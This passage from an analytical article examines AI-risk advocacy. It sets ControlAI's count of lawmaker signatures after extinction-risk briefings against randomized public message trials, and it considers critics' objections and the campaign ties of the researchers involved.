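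ControlAI says many policy experts told it to stick to current issues because politicians would find extinction too extreme. In its experience, persuading lawmakers is easier than getting their attention, informing them or finding something useful for them to do. These results support the argument for candour, at least in showing that a lawmaker can hear a blunt warning about extinction and still be willing to sign something.

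In an online discussion of these results, one critic counted only about 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories, or about 5% of the chamber's 650 members. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. The others had said nothing about AI or talked about matters such as deepfakes and data centres. Another AI-related motion had attracted 33 Commons signatures, so the critic thought that getting 35 was neither very difficult nor very important.

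ControlAI replied that its main point was narrower, that experts had been wrong to say lawmakers wouldn't listen to this message at all. That seems right, and the head of a French group doing similar work also called the number of signatures impressive. But another commenter drew a useful distinction between signing a statement and passing a law that would cost companies a lot of money. A lawmaker might sign a statement after one meeting, but passing such a law would require the lawmaker to believe the argument strongly enough to resist lobbyists and perhaps the party leadership.

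ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, the version for the public, starts with the threat of extinction but asks for "binding rules to prevent the development of dangerous AI models". Someone who cares mainly about bioweapons or deepfakes could support that request without thinking extinction is at all likely. The signatures are therefore evidence that the word "extinction" didn't put these people off, but not that it persuaded them.

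### How both results can be true

The British trial estimated how willing ordinary adults were, on average, to act after reading about a harm, whereas ControlAI counted signatures from politicians who had agreed to a meeting. In the meetings, the politicians could ask questions and hear which scientists and company heads shared the concern. Politicians who accept an invitation to discuss superintelligence are probably also more interested in it than their colleagues.

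A count can also look impressive when the average response is weak. If 5% of the 650 members of the Commons signed and the rest ignored the message, ControlAI would have more than 30 names, but a trial of all 650 would find that the message had hardly any effect on average. The same applies to the public campaign. ControlAI says that more than 200,000 people have signed its statement, but if its advertisements had reached 20 million people (an invented figure), the signers would be about 1% of them.

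The more important measure depends on the campaign's plan. A campaign that wants to pressure a government with the threat of lost votes should pay attention to the message tests, because it needs millions of people to care at least a little. The public's average reaction is much less relevant if the goal is to have an amendment proposed, which takes a few lawmakers who care a lot.

Neither kind of evidence shows how lawmakers would respond to a named mass-casualty attack. ControlAI didn't compare its extinction briefing with one on LLM-enabled attacks among similar lawmakers, so nobody knows which would have won more supporters. A campaign group could find out by randomly assigning several hundred legislators to receive a letter about extinction, an LLM-enabled attack or "catastrophic risk". It could count how many in each group accept a meeting and, a year later, how many have asked a question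 in parliament or proposed an amendment.

### Researchers who also campaign

Several of the people who produced this evidence want to change public opinion as well as measure it. ControlAI is openly a campaign group, and its account of its success is partly an argument for more funding. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that include the Seismic Foundation, and their paper calls for mobilising the public to demand rules for AI. They accept that extinction is a real risk, so they have no obvious reason to want it to test badly, but the result supports the strategy they recommend.

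Social Change Lab is somewhere in between. In its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised campaigners evidence they could use immediately and offered consulting support to at least two AI advocacy groups. Its founder worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. A sceptic might therefore distrust the finding that environmental harms came first, although random assignment makes it harder for researchers to get the answer they prefer, and the organisation registered its plan in advance. Hoes and Gilardi are political scientists at the University of Zurich, and their paper doesn't promote a campaign.

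Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm, which would also guard against catastrophes. They concede that this anger might produce only age limits for chatbots. Even if campaigners won a broader law, they would still have to get mass-casualty attacks written into it.
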